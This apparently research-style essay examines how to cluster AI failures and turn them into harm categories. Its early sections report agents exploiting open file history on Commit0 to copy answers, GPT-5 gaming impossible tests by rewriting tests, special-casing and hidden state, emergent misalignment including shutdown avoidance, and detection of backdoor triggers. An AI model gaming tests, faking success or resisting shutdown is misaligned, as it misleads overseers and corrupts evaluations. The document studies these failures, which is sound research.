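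These ranks measure how quickly a reviewer finds a suspicious action, not whether the actions around it share a cause. The cases were also confirmed mechanically. On SWE-bench, any command that displayed the file history counted, although a programmer might have an innocent reason to look. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, made the opposite error. It called an agent's use of the history to retrieve the answer "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a description of the exploit. To avoid both errors, someone has to check what such actions achieve.

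### Closing the shortcut on Commit0

The Commit0 finding allowed such a check. On the map, actions in which agents searched the files' history formed a cluster where the model MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually active. The team read some of these actions and found that the agent had located the original code and copied it. The benchmark's designers had removed the code from the current files but left it in the history. OpenHands, which ran the evaluations, closed off the history and tested the models again, as Neubig (2026) reports in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*.

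| Model | Score before | Score after | Tasks lost, if there were 16 | Running time before and after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 5 | 376; 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2 | 826; 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 2 | 838; 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 2 | 1,411; 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2 | 2,314; 2,921 |

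Apart from rounding, all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. Each fall of about 12.5 points would then be a net loss of two tasks. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance. If closing the history had no effect, a changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Two changed results would both be losses a quarter of the time, and five would all be losses about 3% of the time.

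The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is therefore fairly strong, especially as people had read the copied code and the model took nearly four times as long without it. MiniMax-M2.1 also slowed down sharply, which makes its smaller loss more believable. DeepSeek's model got faster, which is unexpected for an agent that had lost a shortcut, though it may have given up sooner. Four models chosen in advance would be unlikely to all lose tasks by luck, but Zhong and colleagues compared fifteen models and list only "the five affected models", which would leave out any model whose score rose by luck.

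If the smaller losses are real, the cause extended beyond the distinctive cluster, and a developer who counted only the actions in MiniMax-M2.5's cluster would underestimate how much the open history had distorted the scores. Hodoscope subtracts the average density of the other groups, so a shortcut that several models use partly cancels out. The team acknowledges that the signal weakens when misbehaviour is equally common in all groups.

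Neubig's view that the issue was "with the benchmark setup, not the model itself" is reasonable for people who maintain a benchmark, but it does not explain why MiniMax-M2.5 exploited the open history so much more than the other models, which all had the same access. Closing the history removed the opportunity but not whatever made that model look for it. In the SWE-bench case, the agents' actions looked almost the same, but the opening came from outdated software images, which closing the history on Commit0 would not fix. The two cases are different kinds of failure if they are sorted by environmental flaw, but they may be the same kind if they are sorted by what the agents were trained to do.

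### Three ways to game a test

ImpossibleBench raises the same question within a single model. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original, solvable ones, and found several clusters that occurred only on the impossible tasks. In one, the agent rewrote the tests so that its program would pass. In another, it added special cases to the program for particular tests. In a third, the program kept a hidden record of earlier events, such as whether a function had already run, so that it could return the inconsistent answers a test required. The team calls these a taxonomy of strategies rather than a single category of "cheating".

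These failures need different safeguards. Making the test files read-only would stop the agent from rewriting them, but it would not stop the special cases or the hidden records, which the agent puts in the program itself. A common cause is also plausible, because all the clusters appeared when the tasks became impossible, and a reward for passing tests would encourage any method that works.

A developer could lock the test files to help show whether the methods share a cause. If the agent then wrote more special cases, the methods would look like substitutes, which would be a reason to attribute them to one tendency. If it used the other methods no more than before, the case for separate causes would be stronger. The developer could also tell the agent to stop and report any test that contradicts its instructions, and see whether all three methods become rarer together.

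Listing the strategies separately had mixed effects on AI judges. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of gaming to the judges' instructions. This raised GPT-4.1's AUC, its ability to rank gamed runs above honest ones, from 0.679 to 0.712, but lowered the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.967 to 0.926. They suspect that the examples made the stronger judge focus on particular forms of gaming. If so, a description of the common tendency might help it more than a list of clusters.

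### One cause, many looks

Failures that look nothing alike can also come from one change in training. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to someone who wanted quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that harmful answers made up 20% of the samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as teaching material for a security course.

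Zhong and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) among the evidence that a model which learns to cheat for rewards in training can develop wider misbehaviour, including avoiding shutdown. An algorithm that clusters failures by their descriptions would probably separate gamed tests from disabled shutdown scripts, even where the same training produced both.

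Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a common cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few texts. From 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects. The feature with the strongest effect was usually active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Changing the feature in both directions gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

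However, the ten features did not all produce the same behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause such errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The features may be parts of one mechanism, or of several related mechanisms that the same training activates.

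Other evidence also suggests that the failures have a partly shared cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training amplified features for the same themes, including sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, in all four models it examined. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that, in addition to the shift towards bad characters, the model's representation of the different characters it can play breaks down.

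Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the visible results vary. They trained eight models on thirteen datasets and scored each of the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For each behaviour, 0 meant no change from the original model and 1 meant the worst possible change. They then compared 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical overall rates of misalignment. The median pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where its two models were furthest apart, compared with 0.07 when the team resampled the questions for one model. They trained each combination only once, so part of the difference may be chance variation in training. Even so, a developer who knows that a model has emergent misalignment can't predict from its overall rate which failures will be most common.

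Two experiments tried to remove the shared cause. In one, Nadaf had a model read the same replies with the speaker described beforehand as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. This gave a few directions that represent a reckless character, before the model had any harmful training. Blocking those directions throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

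Blocking the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, giving bad advice on one subject. Nadaf suggests that this behaviour may belong to the same reckless disposition, in which case its disappearance is what we would expect from a shared cause. But the intervention may also have removed the model's general ability to represent a bad character, which would produce the same result. When Nadaf blocked the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. The directions were apparently necessary for misalignment to develop in this one model, but other processes may help maintain it.

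In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of a small model trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information between words, by how far each moved the model's activity in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for every version. Returning each version's top five to their original behaviour lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Random sets of heads had little effect on the financial and sports versions but lowered the medical rate to 33.5%, about a third of the full reduction. The overlap is good evidence that the versions share part of a mechanism. It does not show that they share all of it, because the study used nine test prompts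 and some misalignment remained in every version.

The phenomenon may also be less robust than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but later traced most of the effect to differences in response length, which had changed at the same time.

### Grouping failures by what happens inside the model

Descriptions of failures may hide their causes, so a developer might cluster the model's internal activity instead. This can separate failures that look alike. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that researchers can change either behaviour without affecting the other. A developer who clustered summaries of these failures might well have put both under "sycophancy"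 and looked for a single fix.

A model's internal activity reflects everything it processes, including topic and style, not just what went wrong. Nadaf compared how consistently different features appeared across four subjects, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Writing style scored 0.801 and the reckless character only 0.513, so an analyst looking for the most consistent internal pattern would have found writing style.

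In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) ran into the same problem with a model that refused harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, separated requests with triggers from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10. With so few, the large difference between harmful and harmless requests hid the smaller difference the triggers made, as topic hid cause in the toy data.

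They instead analyse the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They subtract the original model's weights from the retrained model's, find the main directions of change and flag any input that produces unusual activity along them. This caught 93% to 100% of the triggers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For topics that developers had trained models to forget, it caught between 36% and 95%. The method needs no examples of the failure, which helps when looking for something unknown. But it needs the original model, and someone has to decide how many directions to keep and what each one means.

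Experiments on a model's weights and on its activity can also lead to different conclusions. When Nadaf stopped training from changing certain weights along the reckless directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Blocking the same directions in the activity had removed it completely. The two experiments trained different parts of the model, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who had looked only at the weights might have dismissed the directions as irrelevant.

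Naming the internal groups raises the same problems as naming clusters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes such explanations for relying on "subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internals. Wang and colleagues named their features by reading sample texts, with help from a language model, but their steering results do not depend on the names. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that do not intervene on the model's internals.

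*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used features from one model to tag transcripts of another model learning to play the board game Diplomacy. The researchers turned the features into hypotheses about how the player changed during training, and AI judges used these to guess which of two passages came later. The judges guessed significantly better with 45% of the single features and 90% of the groups that a language model had made from them. But in tests with people, even features that seemed interesting could be worse than useless. Because the features came from the model that read the transcripts, not from the player, they could describe the player's behaviour but not the process that produced it.

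Clustering failures by the model's internals therefore replaces one representation with another. The new representation may be closer to the cause, but its main advantage is that developers can change it and see how the model then behaves.

### Removing the supposed cause

A developer can also ask a language model directly whether two failures share a mechanism. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang and colleagues have a model compare the explanation, the trigger and the proposed correction for each failure. They keep a group together only if its members are, on average, clearly more similar to one another than any of them is to a failure outside the group. Including the correction is useful because it identifies a repair that should work, but the model's judgment remains a hypothesis until someone makes that repair.

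The best-supported test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the whole cluster disappears, and only that cluster. Yang requires part of this, counting something as a failure mode only if researchers can manipulate it. In the toy example of 800 failures, the deferential cluster would pass this test if removing every false claim from the prompts stopped all 400 deferential failures and none of the 400 invented sources.

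| Proposed cluster | Failures inside that disappear | Failures outside that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Medical failures | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Deferential medical failures | 200 of 200 | 200 of 600 |
| Deferential failures | 400 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

Only half the failures in the medical cluster disappear, so the developer should split it. All the failures in the deferential medical cluster disappear, but so do 200 failures outside it, so that cluster is only part of a larger group. Only the cluster of all deferential failures passes both parts of the test.

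Some real failures will disappear on any second attempt, so a repair needs to be compared with an unchanged rerun. If 30% disappear in the unchanged rerun and 35% after the repair, the repair has probably achieved little. The repair also needs to be compared with an arbitrary intervention of similar strength, because a crude change to the model's internals may come close to switching the model off, which would remove every cluster. Nadaf and Haseeb & Tahir used random directions and random heads as controls. Both also checked what else their interventions changed, which is just as important because a repair that makes the model refuse every medical question would also empty the medical cluster.

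If a failure persists after the developer removes a suspected cause, that cause may still have contributed to the original failure, because a second cause could be enough by itself. For example, an agent that can't edit the tests may write a special case instead, and its run still counts as gamed. The developer may have to block both methods, first separately and then together. A failure can also stop while its underlying cause remains. The order to Gemini, for instance, might have overridden a tendency to avoid shutdown without removing it. Varying the strength of the order or testing the model in new situations would help show whether the tendency is still there.

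Internal features raise a further difficulty because they are parts of the process they are supposed to explain. Craver proposed that a component belongs to a mechanism if changing the component changes the whole and changing the whole changes the component. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes Baumgartner and Casini's objection that nobody can change a whole independently of its parts, so the two halves of the test are not separate experiments. Steering the toxic persona up and down avoids this problem because both changes act on the part. It shows that the feature contributes to the misbehaviour, but the feature would be the whole cause only if the failures stopped completely in its absence.

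## Whether a group of failures is a category of harm

If one repair stops every failure in a cluster and none outside it, the developer knows that the failures share a cause. Their effects may still range from a wasted minute to a death, so the developer also needs to know what damage each failure did, and to whom, before calling the cluster a harm category.

### What makes a failure harmful

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". By this definition, an output alone can't show whether anyone was harmed. If a model gives ten times the safe dose of a drug, a patient may die if a nurse follows the answer, but the same sentence hurts nobody in a novelist's draft. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023)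 gives the example of a street address, which may be harmful if the user asked where a chief executive lives and harmless if they asked for the nearest McDonald's.

Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who receives it. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing how language models harm disabled people, has a category for instructions that are unsafe given a disability the user has mentioned. The same exercise plan could belong in that category for one user and be good advice for another.

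Calling an outcome a harm also requires a standard to judge it by. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make this standard explicit. They give each outcome a number u between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person, and they set a default d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms the person if it causes an outcome o, rather than a better outcome o′ that goes with some alternative event, and

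u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

In the clinic, suppose recovery is worth 1, poisoning is worth 0.2, and the default is 1. The wrong dose harms the patient because 0.2 is below the default and a correct answer would have led to recovery. In the novelist's case, nobody's outcome changes.

The definition has to account for causes as well as compare outcomes. Suppose that if the model had answered correctly, a misprinted label would have led the nurse to give the same overdose. The patient would have been no better off, so simply comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding some facts fixed in the comparison, in this case that the label did not actually mislead anyone.

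The default depends on norms. Take a diner who decides not to tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving one, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner withholds the same money but merely fails to benefit the waiter. Beckers and colleagues do not offer a general rule for choosing the default, and they regard room for disagreement about it as an advantage of their definition.

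The same question arises when a chatbot refuses to help. A user whose chatbot won't explain a drug label is worse off than if it had answered, but whether the refusal harms them depends on whether they were entitled to expect an answer. They might be if their hospital had told them to use the chatbot for such questions. The 810 bare refusals in the chatbot study form a recognisable cluster, but nobody can say whether they are harms without choosing a default to compare them with.

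The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes harm as subjective and guided by social norms and laws that vary around the world. Even so, some judgements of harm are less doubtful than others. For example, hardly anyone would choose a default that treats poisoning a patient as acceptable.

### The toy data with consequences

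Suppose the developer of the toy model finds out what happened after each of the 800 failures.

| Kind of failure | Nobody acted on it | Someone lost time or money | Someone was injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, defers to the user | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Medicine, invents a source | 160 | 32 | 8 |
| Programming, defers to the user | 150 | 49 | 1 |
| Programming, invents a source | 140 | 59 | 1 |
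| Total | 600 | 180 | 20 |

The two programming failures that led to injuries happened while people were writing software for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. The 20 injuries therefore come from both topics and both causes, as do the 180 losses of time or money.

No algorithm could recover these groups from the original representation, because all 200 cases of medical deference have the same coordinates, (0, 0), whether they injured someone or nobody acted on them. Adding more failures or choosing a better number of clusters would not supply the missing information.

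The clusters can still show where to look. The medical cluster contains 18 of the 20 failures that injured someone, so a safety team with little time should start there. But 382 of the cluster's 400 failures injured nobody, so counting them all as "medical injuries" would overstate the number of injuries more than twentyfold.

### What clusters can add to a list

The argument against treating clusters as harm categories is that harm depends on consequences and norms, while an embedding represents only an output and perhaps the request that led to it. Two outputs with similar embeddings can therefore cause different harms, and the same harm can result from outputs whose embeddings are far apart.

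Real collections of failures often lack this information too. Li and colleagues examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people or groups who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. A developer's log of conversations would record what the user asked for but usually not what happened to the subject. Kour and colleagues provide more direct evidence that clusters and harm classes differ. They grouped questions that drew harmful answers from models, and the groups often cut across the seven harm classes they had defined in advance.

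Text can contain evidence of harm, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. A reply that encourages someone with anorexia to skip meals is clearly dangerous from the text alone. A language model could add to each summary a guess about who might be hurt, and clusters of those summaries would probably resemble harm categories more closely. But clustering would not check these guesses, just as it does not check guesses about causes, and the norms would be those of whoever wrote the instructions.

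Bennion and colleagues reported six "harm categories" in benchmark prompts, but acknowledge that the benchmarks' implicit Western views of harm may have skewed the categories. They told the language model that named the clusters to use "Other" for anything outside the existing list of harms. It never did, so the clusters produced no harm that was missing from the list.

Defenders of clustering can reply that clusters need not encode harm to be useful. A cluster can draw attention to cases that no list anticipated, and people can then judge whether they are harmful. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for a version of this in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They selected 575,000 posts about harm from AI out of 5.7 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. A language model extracted short concepts from the selected posts, merged similar ones in batches and arranged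 the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The language model grouped the concepts without relying on distances between embeddings, but like clustering, this method starts from the data instead of a list.

The team compared the new taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list with 24 subdomains. The taxonomy fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. It also contained harms that the expert list lacked, such as unfair treatment of delivery drivers by the algorithms that set their pay, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

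The method probably worked because people on Reddit describe what happened to them and why it upset them, so their posts contain consequences and norms that a log of model outputs usually lacks. The researchers also made judgements about what counted as harm before the grouping began. For example, they decided that a post about a hypothetical harm counted only if it clearly expressed distress such as anxiety or dread. Even so, when they checked a sample of the posts their filter accepted, only 70% were about harm from AI.

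Finding posts that express grief over AI companions does not settle whether ending the service harms users or only stops benefiting them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin normally has no claim to the clubs, but he might if he had worked as Batman's caddy for years and received a set every season. A company that encouraged users to rely on a companion for years may likewise have raised the default against which harm is judged. The posts are evidence that users suffer when the service ends, but people still have to decide what the company owed those users.

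### Frequency and severity

Clustering algorithms pick out common failures more readily than rare ones. If HDBSCAN has a minimum cluster size of 10, a serious failure that occurs three times can't form its own cluster, however distinctive it is. The algorithm will either label the three cases as noise or put them in a larger cluster of milder failures. K-means with few clusters will usually put them in a larger cluster too.

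Collecting more data helps only slowly. If the grave failure makes up one in 10,000 of all failures, a collection of 30,000 would contain about three cases. A collection of 100,000 would contain ten on average, but about 46% of such collections would still have fewer than ten. Lowering the minimum cluster size to three would let the grave failure form a cluster, along with many chance groups of three.

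The difference in frequency can be large. Among the incidents they studied, Li and colleagues recorded 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft but only five deaths and two bodily injuries. Their category of physical harm, which also includes self-harm and property damage, has nine cases. If a cluster needed at least 10 cases, these nine could not have formed one even if their descriptions had been nearly identical.

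*Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition that Beckers and colleagues use so that it also measures how much harm an event does. For a given alternative, the amount is

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

or the shortfall from the default or from the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives are relevant, the largest shortfall counts. In the clinic, the wrong dose does 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of harm. If the patient was already so ill that a correct dose would have led only to an outcome worth 0.6, the harm is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

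Severity weights can reverse a ranking by frequency. In the toy data, losses of time or money are nine times as common as injuries. If each loss counts as 0.01 and each injury as 0.5, the losses add up to 1.8 and the injuries to 10. These totals depend on contestable weights and on the assumption, which many people would reject, that enough small losses can outweigh a grave harm. Reporting frequency and severity separately is safer.

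Severity also depends on whose interests count. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rated incidents only by the damage to the organisation that deployed the AI system. Two types of problem each made up about 10% of the incidents but differed in severity. Replies that lost track of the conversation usually had little impact, while cases where users manipulated the system into breaking its rules more often had a medium or high impact. Because coverage in major international media counted as high severity, an unreported injury could rank below an embarrassing joke that was widely reported.

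By contrast, "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction" applied to 45% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues studied, but they consider it a lower priority for policymakers because ordinary product improvements can address many of the complaints.

### Lists built from policies and incidents

People can also write harm categories without clustering. An appendix to the preprint of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* lists fourteen earlier taxonomies. Eight drew at least partly on literature reviews and five on incident reports, with one using both. The rest relied on sources such as government policies or expert workshops.

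*HarmProfile* is an example of a top-down taxonomy, a list of categories written in advance from policy, law or theory. The team compared safety standards, AI companies' usage policies and earlier benchmarks, kept the categories that recurred and merged near-duplicates. This produced 15 categories with 57 subcategories, ranging from fraud to bad medical advice. The team collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models only after setting these categories. Different models did worst in different categories, which a single safety score would not show.

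A fixed list makes such comparisons possible because the categories are the same for every model. But every text already belonged to one of the fifteen categories, so the collection could not reveal a new one. The team later clustered the texts into 131 themes, which add detail about what models write. The texts also show what a model can produce, not whether anyone was harmed. They may still qualify as harm under the definition in CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), which includes the potential for harm, but someone would have to judge how likely each text was to lead to damage.

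Li and colleagues combined existing lists of harms and of system failures, then revised both as they read about real incidents. One harm was new to them, "overburdening ecosystems", which covers cases such as magazines that closed their submission portals after a flood of AI-written stories. Their final lists contain 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in 4. The failure modes include acts by the user as well as faults in the software.

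One failure mode can be linked to several categories of harm, and one harm can depend on two failures. Malicious use was the failure mode most often associated with four categories of harm: loss of autonomy, political and economic harm, psychological harm, and financial harm. When lawyers or litigants presented false AI-generated information in court, the model had made it up and the user had failed to check it, and preventing either failure would have prevented the harm.

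Judging by the published counts, several harms from one failure seem much more common than several failures behind one harm. The counts add up to 802 harms across 499 incidents, so if every incident had at least one harm, about 61% had two, the maximum the coders allowed. The failure modes add up to only 557, so at most about 12% of incidents had more than one. The 12% figure may be too low, because news reports often don't explain what went wrong inside a system. Li and colleagues also warn that their data cannot establish causes.

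They also coded the worst case when a report left it unclear whether anyone was harmed. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot's advice, and the coders treated that decision as wrong. This rule avoids missing serious harms, but it means some of the counts record only possible harm.

Le Jeune and colleagues used a stricter standard of evidence. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 in which the harmful conversation, or a large part of it, was public. Their ten hazard categories overlap, so a conversation can belong to several. They argue that top-down lists are speculative and may miss actual failures. Their list shows how much the choice of victim matters, because it includes "Brand Damaging Conduct", and reputational damage accounts for 87% of the harms. They concede that they cannot see private incidents and that top-down lists are needed as a complement.

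Some harms will be missing from any collection of failures because the system worked as intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examines more than 200 incidents and identifies six ways AI leads to harm. One is "harm by design", where the system does what its developer meant it to do, such as an app for making fake nude images of real people. Another is "integration harm", where deploying a system in a particular setting has damaging side effects that nobody intended. A test that looks for wrong answers would not detect either.

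| Categories | Built from | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmProfile* | Standards, company policies and benchmarks | Harms that no policy mentions; actual consequences |
| Li and colleagues | 499 reported incidents and earlier lists | Private harms, and harms that build up slowly |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 public conversations | Damage to anyone except the deployer |
| Rowe and colleagues | 575,000 Reddit posts | Rare harms, and people who don't post on Reddit |
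| Clusters of a model's failures | Outputs that a test marked as wrong | Consequences, third parties and rare failures |

### Dividing the work between algorithms and people

Since each approach misses different things, several teams recommend combining them. Rowe and colleagues present their taxonomy as a complement to expert lists, and the team behind Hodoscope leaves it to human reviewers to decide which unusual actions are bad. In a combined procedure, an algorithm would propose groups and people would turn some of them into harm categories:

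1. Before clustering, people decide what counts as a failure, whose interests matter and what standard to judge outcomes by.
2. The algorithm groups the failures, and people read examples from each group as well as a sample of the failures it left out.
3. For each group, they write down who could suffer, what kind of damage is involved and which cases fall outside the category.
4. They merge groups that do the same damage and split groups that do different kinds.
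5. They rank the categories by severity, with frequency shown separately.

Any death or serious injury should go straight to a reviewer, whatever its cluster, because the second step could easily miss it.

The fourth step needs a rule for when two harms are different. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which lists 66 types of harm, proposes removing a category and checking whether the remaining ones can still express every harm without losing moral meaning. In the toy data, "injury from medical answers" and "injury from programming answers" could merge into "bodily injury", since the topic makes no moral difference, but "bodily injury" could not merge with "lost time or money". The test makes people give reasons, but it depends on what they consider morally distinct, so two careful people could end up with lists of different lengths.

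It is therefore important to measure whether judges agree. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they give the same answer, but they will sometimes agree by chance. Most coefficients correct for this with the formula

(p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate c, which matters a great deal for rare harms.

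Suppose two judges read 100 failures and mark those that could cause serious injury. Both mark the same two, each marks two others that the other judge does not, and they agree that the remaining 94 are safe. Their raw agreement is 96%. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement as 0.04² + 0.96² ≈ 0.92, which gives a mediocre score of about 0.48. Gwet's AC1 estimates it as 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.08, which gives a nearly perfect score of about 0.96. A safety team may find it more useful to know that the judges agreed on only two of the six failures that either considered dangerous.

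In a study by Rowe and colleagues, two researchers checked whether all, some or none of the categories that the language model had assigned to each of 60 posts were correct. They gave the same answer for 71.7% of the posts, for an AC1 of 0.645. The team attributes the modest score to ambiguous posts and the blurred boundaries of the harms. Even that score may overstate how clear the categories are, because both researchers saw the model's answer first. Having them choose categories independently would be a harder test.

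Li and colleagues trained on a tenth of their incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This is a sensible way to produce one answer per incident, but teams using it should also keep the original answers, because the disagreements show which categories were hard to apply.

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, since people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same harms. A panel without disabled members, for instance, might agree that an exercise plan is safe when it is unsafe for some disabled people. Choosing judges who could suffer the harm themselves reduces this risk, though it may lower agreement.

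When judges disagree, it helps to know whether they disagree about facts or norms. Using the definition from Beckers and colleagues, each judge can record what happened to the person, what would have happened otherwise and what the person was entitled to expect. Two judges might disagree about whether a refusal harmed a patient because one thinks the patient found the answer elsewhere, which more evidence could settle. But if they disagree about whether the patient had a right to an answer, more evidence about the patient won't help, and the team has to choose a standard and state it alongside the category.
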